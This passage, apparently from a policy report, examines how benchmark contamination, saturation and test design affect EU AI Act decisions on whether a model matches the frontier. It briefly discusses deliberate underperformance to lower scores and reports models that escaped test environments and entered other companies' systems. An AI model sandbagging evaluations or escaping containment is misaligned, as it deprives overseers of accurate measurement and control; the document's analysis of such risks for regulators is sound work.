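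They also looked for signs of memorisation by measuring whether Qwen2.5-VL was more confident about a question's original wording than about a paraphrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on MMBench-Live, both statistically significant. But Qwen2.5-VL can't have memorised the MMBench-Live questions, because the models that wrote them came out after it. The difference on MMBench-Live must have another cause, such as clumsier wording in the paraphrases, and the same cause may account for about half of the difference on MMBench.

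### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

A forecasting benchmark consists of questions about future events, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month. Nobody can leak the answers because they don't exist yet. For ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects forecasts from models and scores them once the outcomes are known.

A common scoring rule is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose each event in a set has an 80% chance of happening. If the reference model correctly forecasts 80% for each and the candidate forecasts 70%, their expected scores are 0.16 and 0.17. The candidate still scores better on the fifth of questions where the event doesn't happen, so luck can easily hide the difference. The expected gap reaches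 1.96 standard errors at about 250 independent questions. Real question sets need more, because several questions may depend on the same election or market.

If a test uses forecasts that take three months to resolve, its results would come after the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission unless the provider had started the test well before.

An evaluator also can't test a new model on old forecasting questions, because the model's training data may include the outcomes. The older and newer models both have to forecast the same new events. The older model's information is less up to date, so the evaluator has to give both the same recent news to compare their judgement fairly. Even then, the comparison measures forecasting and is only weak evidence of ability in programming or mathematics.

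### The same score on two editions

Suppose a reference model scores 80% on edition A of a renewed test, and months later a candidate scores 80% on edition B. An evaluator then runs the reference model on edition B, where it scores 88%. The candidate is therefore 8 points behind the reference model on the same edition, even though their original scores matched.

The Rasch model can convert the candidate's score to edition A's scale. It uses log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the score as a fraction. Treating all the questions in an edition as equally difficult, the calculation is:

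- The reference model's log-odds are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 on edition A and ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 on edition B, so edition B is easier by about 0.61 units.
- The candidate's log-odds on edition B are 1.39, so on edition A they would be about 1.39 − 0.61 = 0.78.
- Log-odds of 0.78 correspond to a score of about 69%.

| | Edition A | Edition B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 88% |
| Candidate | about 69% (calculated) | 80% |

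Real editions mix easy and hard questions, but this changes the result only slightly. If half of each edition were four units harder than the other half, the candidate's converted score would be 70%. Assuming that one ability determines all the scores is riskier. If edition B had more geometry and the reference model were good at geometry, edition B would seem easier than it was for the candidate.

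Chance matters more. The converted score combines the errors of three measured scores, so its 95% range is about 53% to 81% with 200 questions in each edition, and 62% to 74% with 1,000. The direct comparison on edition B, 88% against 80%, is more precise. Even with 200 questions, the gap is 2.2 standard errors. An evaluator who has run both models on edition B therefore doesn't need the conversion.

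The evaluator should run the older model on the newer edition rather than run the candidate on edition A. Edition A has been public for months, so the candidate may have trained on it.

LiveBench's published scores are biased in the opposite direction from the example, because White and colleagues prefer to replace the oldest and easiest tasks. The average score of models present from the start fell by about 1.2% over the first two updates. A newer candidate that matches the reference model's old score may therefore be slightly stronger than the reference model, and a provider could use published scores from different dates to help argue that its model is behind.

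White and colleagues also found that the ranking barely changed between editions, with correlations above 0.997. But most questions carried over from one edition to the next, since the first update kept the old questions and added 90 to make 1,000, and the second replaced 132. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how stable the ranking would be if every question were replaced.

Epoch AI's *LiveBench* describes each release as a fixed set of tasks with fixed judging rules, which allows like-for-like comparisons within that release. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench* software lets users choose a release by date, so an evaluator can run both models on the same release.

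### Anchors and missing reference models

If nobody can run the reference model on edition B, the evaluator needs an anchor, meaning a question or model used in both editions. The simplest anchors are repeated questions. By design, successive editions of LiveBench share about five-sixths of their questions, but under its plan none of an edition's questions would remain after about six months.

Published anchor questions can become contaminated. Suppose edition B repeats some questions from edition A as anchors. The reference model scored 80% on them when they were new, and the candidate would score 69% without exposure. If 40% of them were in the candidate's training data, and it solves 95% of those and 69% of the rest, it scores 79%. The evaluator would then conclude that edition B was no easier than edition A and, wrongly, that the two models were almost equal.

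Keeping the anchor questions secret avoids this, but then they need the same protection as any other private test set.

Older open models make safer anchors, because anyone can store their parameters and run the same model again. If several of them score 0.61 units higher on edition B than on edition A, the evaluator can infer, without running the reference model, that edition B is easier by that amount. The anchors' training must have ended before either edition appeared, and the software and settings must stay the same. The anchors also need to be fairly capable, because if a model scores 2% on both editions, the evaluator learns very little about a difference in difficulty.

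Each conversion adds error. If every monthly link between editions has a standard error of 0.1 units, six links together have a standard error of about 0.24. A converted score of 80% would then be consistent with anything from 71% to 87%, before counting the error in the candidate's own score.

The provider of a closed reference model can withdraw it, so the model may no longer be available when a dispute arises. The provider can also change the model without renaming it, which is harder to notice. In the example, suppose the evaluator unknowingly runs an improved version of the reference model on edition B and gets 92% instead of 88%. Edition B would seem easier than it is, and the candidate's converted score would fall from 69% to 58%. This error would help the candidate's provider if it were trying to show that its model is behind.

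### Publishing a test that models cannot learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) criticises renewed tests because developers soon absorb the new questions into training data, and because a changing test makes it hard to track progress over the years. The paper proposes publishing a test once, in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from.

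Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish a test's correct answers but replace each question with numbers that a language model computes when reading it. In a transformer, the usual kind of language model, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, and the model stores these in a "KV cache". To write an answer, the model needs only this cache and one more list of numbers, which describes the last token just before the final layer. Standard training needs the tokens themselves, which would not be published.

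The scheme has three requirements:

- Recovering the questions from the numbers has to be impractical.
- A model has to perform about as well with the numbers as with the text.
- Evaluators have to be able to translate the numbers for other models, since each model has its own internal format.

The test's owner would produce the numbers with one widely used model. Al-Lawati and colleagues call it an "anchor model", but "encoding model" is a clearer name here because the model does not link two editions. Its numbers can be translated for another model by calculating a conversion from the two models' parameters, or by running both models on the same few hundred sample texts and describing each question by its similarity to those texts.

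This could work well against accidental contamination. A program that gathers web pages would collect only long lists of numbers, and standard training on those would teach a model nothing about the questions.

A developer that wanted the questions could probably recover them. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct text from a KV cache, but say these work much less well on the attention designs of many newer models. A simpler attack should work on those models too, because in the first layer of a standard transformer, a token's value depends only on the token itself. Anyone with the encoding model's parameters could compute the value for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000, and match each published entry to its token.

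Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss adding noise and scrambling the cache, either of which would make this harder. They also suggest keeping the encoding model's parameters secret where necessary. That would block the lookup, but then only the model's owner could encode new tests or calculate translations from its parameters, so everyone would again depend on a trusted custodian.

The first two requirements also conflict. If a model can answer a question from the numbers as well as from the text, it can presumably follow an instruction to repeat the question.

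A developer might not need the text, because it could feed the published numbers to its model as fixed context and train the model to produce the published answers. The definition of contamination resistance that Al-Lawati and colleagues use covers only "current standard LLM training methods", and this method would not be one of them.

An evaluator would need the developer's help to test a closed model, because the numbers have to be inserted into the model's internal memory and an ordinary API accepts only inputs such as text and images. The developer could refuse, or run the test itself and keep the numbers. An evaluator wouldn't need help to test an open model, but can already test one on secret questions without showing them to anyone.

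Translation could also create a false gap between two models. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence that it works best between similar designs. If translation lowered the reference model's score by 1 point and the candidate's by 6, two equal models would appear 5 points apart. They suggest comparing scores on encoded and plain versions of existing benchmarks, which would show how large these losses are.

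The format is also a poor fit for multi-turn tests and for agent tests in which each action changes what the model sees next, so it would exclude interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3.

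## How would the method proposed to the Commission cope with saturation and contamination?

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a detailed method for using benchmark scores to decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities. Three outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025. The method combines a model's scores on several public tests into one number, then compares that number with a reference model's. According to a notice in the publication, its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The experts also leave open whether their method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

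### One score from several tests

The proposed set has six benchmarks. Four consist of questions or short tasks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and the hardest level of MATH, called MATH-level-5. The other two test agents, using 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified and a reduced version of MLE-bench, which covers machine-learning engineering. Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrate the method without the agent tests, on results from 33 models. With each test score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, their formula is:

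score = 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique used here to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this sum as general capability, and it accounts for 69% of the variation in their data.

Under the proposed method, a model has high-impact capabilities if its score reaches that of a reference model. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Article 51 leaves the scope of "high impact capabilities" to technical experts, but these experts would leave the central choice, which model to use as the reference, to the enforcement authority, which would decide on legal, policy and risk grounds. The experts use GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, only as an illustration, and write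 that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

Weaker models would be screened out early to save money. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, 40% on GPQA Diamond or 45% on MATH-level-5 would need no further tests. These percentages are illustrative too. The authority would review the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months.

### How much room the formula leaves in 2026

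A model with full marks on all four tests would score 4.90. Comparable 2026 results exist for only two of the tests, so the table below assumes every model gets full marks on the other two, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. The MMLU-Pro scores come from Vals AI's *MMLU Pro*, and the other measured scores come from CAISI, the US government evaluator. PortBench, CAISI's private software test, is not in the formula but shows how the same models do on harder work.

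| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | Highest possible score | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.1% | 96% | 4.46 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 91% | 4.32 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.3% | 90% | 4.24 | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 84.6% | 87% | 4.07 | 41% |

Assuming full marks is slightly generous. OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 95.2% on MATH-level-5 and 97.0% on HumanEval in the experts' own data, and a model that only equalled it would have a total 0.17 lower. The MMLU-Pro figures have two small weaknesses. Vals AI lists the DeepSeek model as "DeepSeek V4", which is presumably the Pro version. It also shows models five worked examples before each question, while the proposed procedure shows none. This difference seems to matter little, because the results for nine older models on both lists differ by less than three points.

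Without these allowances for the missing tests, GPT-5.5 is at most 0.44 below the maximum. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that solves about half as many PortBench tasks, trails it by only 0.39. In the experts' data from early 2025, o3-mini led GPT-4o by 2.11. The 0.08 gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is smaller than one standard error, even when the only error counted is chance in the choice of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. The proposed procedure averages three runs of that test, which reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers but not the error from the choice of questions.

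If the authority made GPT-5.5 the reference model, DeepSeek V4 Pro would miss the threshold by 0.22. A model of the same ability could close that gap if it had already seen a third of the questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond and got all of those right.

The two agent tests might restore some headroom. But SWE-bench Verified has the faulty tests and contamination described earlier, and a sample of 50 problems is so small that two models scoring around 80% would have to differ by about 16 points for the gap to be statistically significant.

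### The effect of five extra points

Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.52 in the experts' data, well below GPT-4o. If contamination raised its result on each of the four tests by five percentage points, its score would rise by 0.51 to about 1.03, over the threshold of 0.99, because the four weights add up to 10.15. It would also pass the early screening at 40%, because its GPQA Diamond result would rise from 35.9% to 40.9%.

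Exposure to 12% of each test would be enough for the model to reach the threshold, if its true success rates without contamination were those in the data and it correctly answered 95% of the questions it had seen. Contamination of GPQA Diamond alone could also be enough if the model had seen roughly a quarter of the questions, which would raise that score to about 50%. Llama 3's developers estimated that contamination could have raised scores on two other benchmarks by 8 and 14 points, so an error of five points is plausible.

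Contamination of the reference model would have the opposite effect. If GPT-4o's results were five points too high on every test, its true score would be 0.49 and Llama 3.1 405B would be slightly ahead of it. The method would then wrongly clear a model that matched its reference. If contamination raised both models' results by the same number of percentage points, the errors would cancel out, but the authority would have to know that the gains were equal.

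Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how well their ranking withstands errors in the scores. They added random noise to every result and compared the new ranking with the old one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.97 when the noise was typically 2.5 points, and 0.91 when it was typically 5 points. They call the approach "clearly sufficiently robust", but describe the analysis as preliminary.

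This check does not represent contamination, which mostly pushes scores up. The noise averages zero, so a gain on one test is often offset by a loss on another. Independent noise of 5 points on each test typically shifts the combined score by about 0.26, half as much as a five-point gain on all four. With the threshold held at 0.99, such noise would put Llama 3.1 405B above it only about 3% of the time.

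Kendall's tau is also a poor measure of errors at the threshold. Its five extra points move Llama 3.1 405B into the class with extra legal duties, but it overtakes only four of the other 32 models, so tau is still 0.98.

The experts also removed each benchmark in turn and again found similar rankings, with tau between 0.91 and 0.93. This check could be more useful, because an authority could repeat it for a disputed model and look only at whether that model stays above the reference model. In the example where only GPQA Diamond is contaminated, removing that test and keeping the other weights puts Llama 3.1 405B back behind GPT-4o. But removing one test won't reveal contamination that affects all of them.

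### When would the authority retire a test?

Hobbhahn and colleagues would exclude saturated benchmarks, which is the right principle. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. The ceiling is normally 100%, but the authority could lower it to allow for faulty questions.

If the ceiling is 100%, the rule would remove GPQA Diamond from the set only once three models each missed fewer than two of its 198 questions, averaged over the three runs. GPT-6 Astra, which holds the record, misses about seven. Artificial Analysis puts Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's lighter range of models, only one point behind it. The rule would therefore keep GPQA Diamond in the set after it had stopped being very useful for comparing the leading models.

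MMLU-Pro would also stay. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because scores have saturated, but the top three scores are 92.4%, 91.6% and 91.5%, far from 99%. If more than 1% of the questions are impossible to get right, even three perfect models could never meet the rule with the ceiling set at 100%. This is a realistic problem, since the checks of GSM8K described earlier found faults in about 5% of its questions.

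Lowering the ceiling helps only if the estimate is accurate, because a half-point error could decide whether the authority retires a test. With MMLU-Pro's ceiling at 92.5%, the top three would fall just within one point of it, and the authority would retire the test. At 93%, the authority would keep it. The experts leave this decision to the authority's discretion and don't propose an audit of the questions.

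They don't seem to rely entirely on the rule themselves. They write that HumanEval may no longer meaningfully separate frontier models, although the three best HumanEval results in their data are 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, all more than a point below 100%.

The statistical definition of saturation that Akhtar and colleagues use would require the top models to be near the ceiling and indistinguishable from each other. Unlike the one-point rule, it accounts for the number of questions. It would not necessarily retire MMLU-Pro either. That test has over 12,000 questions, so the 2.2-point gap between first and fifth place is about six ordinary standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

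The gap may not reflect general capability. GPT-5.5 ranks 21st on Vals AI's list, behind Gemini 3 Flash, which costs a tenth as much per token. A very long test can measure small differences precisely even when they have little to do with which model is more capable. The authority would need to check the ranking against harder tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench v4.0, a test of command-line work, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37%, although their published GPQA Diamond scores are about two points apart.

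The one-point rule also can't detect stagnation. If the three best models each solved 40 of the 50 SWE-bench problems, the authority couldn't rank them on that test, even though their 80% scores would be well below its ceiling.

### Public questions for providers, hidden ones for the authority

Providers can assess their own models only if they have the questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want every item to be publicly available, not just accessible through an API, if the authority expects self-assessment. Elsewhere they suggest hidden test sets to detect overfitting or deliberate underperformance, and an API with hidden benchmarks to avoid contamination. Each suggestion is reasonable, but the same questions can't be both public and hidden, and all six benchmarks in the proposed set are public.

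The experts' other selection criteria also favour tests that models are likely to have seen. A benchmark should be "generally accepted", and the signs they suggest include more than 100 citations and regular use in companies' own comparisons. HumanEval had 5,561 citations in July 2025. They also suggest that a benchmark should take no more than roughly $1,000 and three days' work to set up and run. A new, difficult agent test could fail to meet both the acceptance criterion and these limits. The experts acknowledge that such indicators are arbitrary, and would let the authority use a sample of an expensive test, which would increase the standard error.

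The authority could resolve the conflict by letting providers assess their own models on public questions and keeping matched hidden questions for borderline cases. A provider would then know roughly where its model stood, though the final result could still differ from its estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between public and hidden scores around 40%, the authority would need about 1,500 questions in each set, whereas GPQA Diamond has 198. Testing a closed model would also reveal the hidden questions to its provider.

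Self-assessment isn't essential at present, because the Commission treats only training compute as triggering the duty to notify. The Commission could test models on hidden questions without putting any provider in breach of a rule when the provider couldn't check its own compliance. This would change if a delegated act made benchmark scores a trigger as well.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would also forbid providers to "actively train" on the test questions. This rule covers deliberate cheating, but less clearly covers a developer that collects copies of the questions from the web by accident, or trains on another model's output that contains them. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to reveal violations. But the statistical evidence may be missing, as the failed audits of frontier models showed, and employees can't report a leak they haven't noticed.

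### Scores that are too low

Providers may also want a low score, and Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways of getting one. A developer could make the model less competent, either overall or on the test where a weaker result lowers the total most. It could also run the tests in a way that doesn't bring out the model's full ability.

GPQA Diamond is the obvious target for lowering a model's score, because each point there counts most in the formula. Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.11 in the data, and missing about seven more GPQA questions would bring it down to the threshold.

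The experts rely partly on reputation to deter deliberately low scores, since a poor result makes a model look bad to customers. This deterrent was stronger when companies competed on these tests. A provider can now do badly on HumanEval and advertise its model with results from newer benchmarks. The ban on training with test questions also covers training to lower a score, and detailed instructions leave little freedom in running the question-based tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that agent tests leave more room for manipulation, because the result depends on the tools and software around the model.

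The proposed method's best measure is for the authority to repeat the test. If the authority gets a substantially better result with the methods the provider claims to have used, its result takes precedence. The method has no equivalent rule for a model that scores lower on a hidden test than on the public one, which an authority would expect after contamination.

A rerun would also help with honest mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 ranks 31st of 33 in the experts' data because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. It scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro in that data but 83.2% on Vals AI's list. The experts acknowledge that their data has many such failures and that a real implementation would have to be far more rigorous.

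The procedure also needs a rule for refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Vals AI had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions Claude Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. In the formula, the choice between these scoring rules makes a difference of 1.23, nearly three times the room left above GPT-5.5 in the table. Because the higher score combines two models and the lower one counts refusals as wrong answers, neither is a clean measure of Claude Fable 5's knowledge.

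### Review every six months

The strongest part of the design is that benchmarks are replaced regularly. FrontierMath Tier 4 was probably at its best for distinguishing models for only about six months, so a fixed list of benchmarks written into law could be out of date almost immediately. The experts would let the authority add better benchmarks, including private ones, and they advise that any policy using their method should allow the method itself to be replaced.

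Under the proposal, the authority would also maintain a table of results for models of widely varying ability, with every model tested on every benchmark. When new benchmarks are added, older models in the table that are still available can serve as anchors.

The threshold is harder to update. Hobbhahn and colleagues would place it between the least capable model in the most advanced group and the most capable model outside that group. The authority must already know which models belong to the group, and it can't learn this from a saturated set of tests. It would have to add harder tests before setting the threshold.

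The legal timetable may not fit the proposed review cycle either. The law firm Freshfields describes delegated acts as the route for adding benchmarks. If the Commission named individual tests in such an act, each change to the list could require another three months for objections, which is half the review cycle.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the method. Officials' related publications since the study mostly concern other questions. The Commission announced a 2026 article in *Science* on keeping risk evaluations proportionate, written by staff of the AI Office and the JRC, including two of the study's editors. It has also published a *Call for participants* for a workshop on embedded evaluations and a report on *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The call and the report both concern models with systemic risk, so they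 apply after someone has decided that a model belongs in that class.

The AI Office has meanwhile relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means. Having the authority choose the reference model and the tests would reduce that influence, even if the tests in the first version of the formula are already too easy for the models they would have to compare.

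## What testing record could support a legal finding that a model matches the frontier?

A finding that a model matches the frontier has to withstand a challenge from the company it affects, possibly in court. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that EU judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusions. Equal benchmark scores alone are unlikely to meet that standard, because saturation, contamination or different test settings could have produced the tie.

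### What the record should contain

The faults described so far suggest that a stronger record would have seven parts. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines contains such a list, although official texts support some of the parts.

| Part of the record | Failure it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the test separates a known frontier model from a known weaker one | A tie caused by saturation or stagnation | Inference, in line with recital 111's call for "strong predictors" |
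| Candidate and reference model run under the same conditions | A tie or gap caused by settings or software | Inference; binding rules cover access to a model, not comparisons |
| Secret questions, or questions newer than both models' training | Scores inflated by memory | Inference |
| A contamination file for both models | Correcting one inflated score but not the other | Inference; the Commission can request some of the information |
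| A decision rule fixed before testing | Choosing a test or margin to get the desired answer | Inference |
| A log of who saw the questions and of every run | Unnoticed leaks, or a choice among many attempts | Partly law, which binds appointed experts to confidentiality |
| An expiry date | Comparison with an outdated frontier | Partly guidance, which compares models at the time of notification |

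Before scoring the candidate, the evaluator should check that the test can distinguish an accepted frontier model from a model that other evidence shows to be weaker. In CAISI's results, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 mini by 19 points on PortBench but by only 4 points on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond gap is about 1.3 standard errors, so that test would fail the check.

The weaker model has to be close to the frontier. The original GPT-4 still scores more than 50 points below today's best model on GPQA Diamond, but that gap doesn't help anyone decide whether a new model belongs with the leaders or just behind them.

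"The same conditions" should mean the same tools, computing budget, number of attempts and treatment of refusals. The prompts can differ, because a format that suits one model may lower another's score.

The contamination file would give the date of each model's newest training data, including data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It would also include the results of a search of that data for the test questions, and any transcripts in which a model copied an answer. The log would cover every tested version of each model, so that a provider couldn't submit only the best or worst results.

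The record could sensibly expire after six months, since a designated provider can then request reassessment. It should expire sooner if the questions leak or a clearly stronger model appears. The Commission could not use an expired record for a new decision, but expiry would not cancel an existing decision.

### A decision rule with three results

A statistical test that finds no significant gap between two models has not shown that they are equal. It may simply have too few questions. A better rule starts with a margin, the largest gap at which the candidate still counts as a match. The evaluator then calculates the 95% range for the true gap, which is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

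- if the whole range is below the margin, the candidate matches the reference model;
- if the whole range is above the margin, the candidate is behind;
- if the range includes the margin, the result is undecided.

In the table below, the reference model scores 60% and the margin is 10 points.

| Questions | Candidate's score | Measured gap | 95% range for the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 4 points | −10 to 18 | Undecided |
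| 1,000 | 56% | 4 points | 0 to 8 | Match |
| 100 | 43% | 17 points | 3 to 31 | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 43% | 17 points | 13 to 21 | Behind |

The Act sets no margin, so choosing one is a legal and policy decision. One option is half the gap between the known frontier model and the known weaker one. This would put the boundary midway between a model inside the leading group and one outside it, much as the external experts proposed to the Joint Research Centre.

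This option also makes saturated tests very hard to use. If the two known models score 60% and 40%, the margin is 10 points, and the test needs about 380 questions to give a candidate equal to the frontier model an 80% chance of a "match" result. If they score 96% and 94%, the margin is 1 point, and the test needs about 6,000. Both counts would be higher if they included the error in the margin.

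The rule must also specify which skills count and how to combine the results. If a candidate must match the frontier on all five tests, a model equal to the frontier with an 80% chance of passing each one would pass all five only about a third of the time, assuming the results are independent. The evaluator would need longer tests or a combined score.

Whoever runs the test should deposit the rule before seeing any results. Providers could do this through EU SEND, the platform they already use to send their notifications. The European Commission says the platform ensures the integrity and authenticity of documents.

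### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to request documents and information from providers to assess compliance. Each request must give its legal basis and a deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*). The maximum fine for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

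The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself for two purposes. It may assess the provider's compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. Neither purpose explicitly includes deciding whether a model belongs in that class.

Article 90 partly fills this gap by letting the scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for classification. The Commission may then use its investigative powers to assess the matter. The panel needs only a suspicion, so high scores on saturated tests might justify an alert even though they couldn't support a finding. A provider could still object to an evaluation, because Article 92 expressly mentions only alerts about a concrete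 risk. If the model is open or on general sale, the Commission can avoid this dispute by testing the model without using any special power.

Access to the reference model raises a similar problem, because its provider could argue that an investigation of its model's risks does not cover a comparison with a competitor's model. The Commission could instead include a common set of hidden tests whenever it evaluates a leading model for systemic risk, and keep the results for later comparisons. This would also satisfy the most natural reading of "recorded" in the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

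The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under these rules, the Commission can demand:

- access through an API, to the source code or to the model's parameters;
- access to the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change its state during a test;
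- as much access as the provider's own employees have;
- minimum speed and capacity for the test;
- that the provider switch off any logging that could record the Commission's use of the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation.

These powers could solve much of the secrecy problem with closed models. An evaluator with the parameters can run the test on its own hardware, and one that must use the provider's servers can at least demand that the provider keep no record of the questions. But the rules apply only to access under Article 92, so an evaluator using an ordinary customer account doesn't get this protection.

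The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. For a parity test, the experts should be independent of both companies whose models are being compared, because a bias towards either model would distort the measured gap between them.

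### Frontier models that few people can use

A developer may offer its strongest model only to selected customers, or use it only internally. A model supplied to even a few European customers is presumably on the EU market. But Article 3(63) of the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so an internal model is probably not one of the "most advanced general-purpose AI models", however capable it is. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

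A provider contesting the presumption may have no access to a frontier model with restricted access, but it can compare its own model with a generally available frontier model. If its model is clearly behind the available one, it is also behind any stronger restricted model. Matching the available model wouldn't show that it matches the restricted one, but it could still support classification, because the Act refers to the most advanced models in the plural and both may belong to that group.

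Direct comparison would require the European Commission to test the restricted model, or the developer to give an outside evaluator access to it. The Commission has called a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, who would have employee-like access to a provider's internal models over an extended period. The workshop's questions are about how to assess systemic risk, but the evaluators could also run hidden parity tests.

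### Practice since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

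Mondaq describes one set of requests about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Training data summaries could provide background for a contamination file, but are unlikely to show whether a particular test question was in the data.

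Recipients of the requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. All the companies had answered by early November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said formal investigations were also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

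None of the reported questions concern parity. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties, so the AI Office already puts some models in that class, presumably because of their training compute. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly classified any model based on its capabilities.

The AI Office has limited staff for such work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Brussels Times reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and that the 60-member scientific panel has held its first meeting. The Commission can appoint panel members directly as evaluators, which would be quicker than a public call.

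The European Commission is also developing a system for scoring the qualifications and independence of the outside evaluators that providers use. The scores could help the Commission judge a test that a provider submits, but they would rate the evaluators, not the test's ability to distinguish between the models.

### Secret questions and the right to see the file

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination, but the provider then can't check the evidence against it, including whether the test has faulty questions like those in FrontierMath.

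Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality. The European Commission's implementing regulation has detailed rules that balance access against confidentiality, but only for proceedings that may end in a fine. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the provider gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with confidential parts removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions if the provider hires them and names them in advance. They can't pass on what they read, and the Commission may require them to read it on its premises.

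The Commission's guidelines also give providers access to the file in classification disputes, but they don't say how to handle secret test questions. The Commission could apply the same expert arrangement. The provider itself would receive:

- the decision rule and the test settings;
- a description of each question's subject and format;
- both models' results on each question, with a number in place of its text;
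- a sample of retired questions of the same kind.

The outside expert would see the questions, the answer key and the models' full answers. If the expert checked 100 questions chosen at random and found no faults, the true share of faulty questions would be at most about 3%, at 95% confidence. Those faults could change the gap between the models' scores by no more than about 3 points, so the provider could accept any result decided by a larger margin.

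In a case that could lead to a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. Those 21 days may be enough to check 100 exam questions, but one expert could need many months to check 100 research problems. The Commission can extend the deadline, but it should arrange an independent audit of such research problems before using them.

Switching off the provider's logging keeps the questions secret, but it also leaves the provider without a record of how its own model behaved. The evaluator would have to keep a complete log for the expert, including failed connections and answers that the software cut off.

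This arrangement puts the provider at a disadvantage because the expert can't show the relevant transcript to the provider's engineers, who are most likely to notice that a setting severely reduced the model's performance. The expert could ask the Commission to release selected transcripts after removing the question, or to rerun the disputed part with corrected settings.

The evaluator could publish the questions after retiring them, so that anyone could check the test. This would come too late for the original hearing, but could help in a later court case or request for reassessment. To prove that the questions had not changed in the meantime, the evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash of them before the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file would produce a different code.

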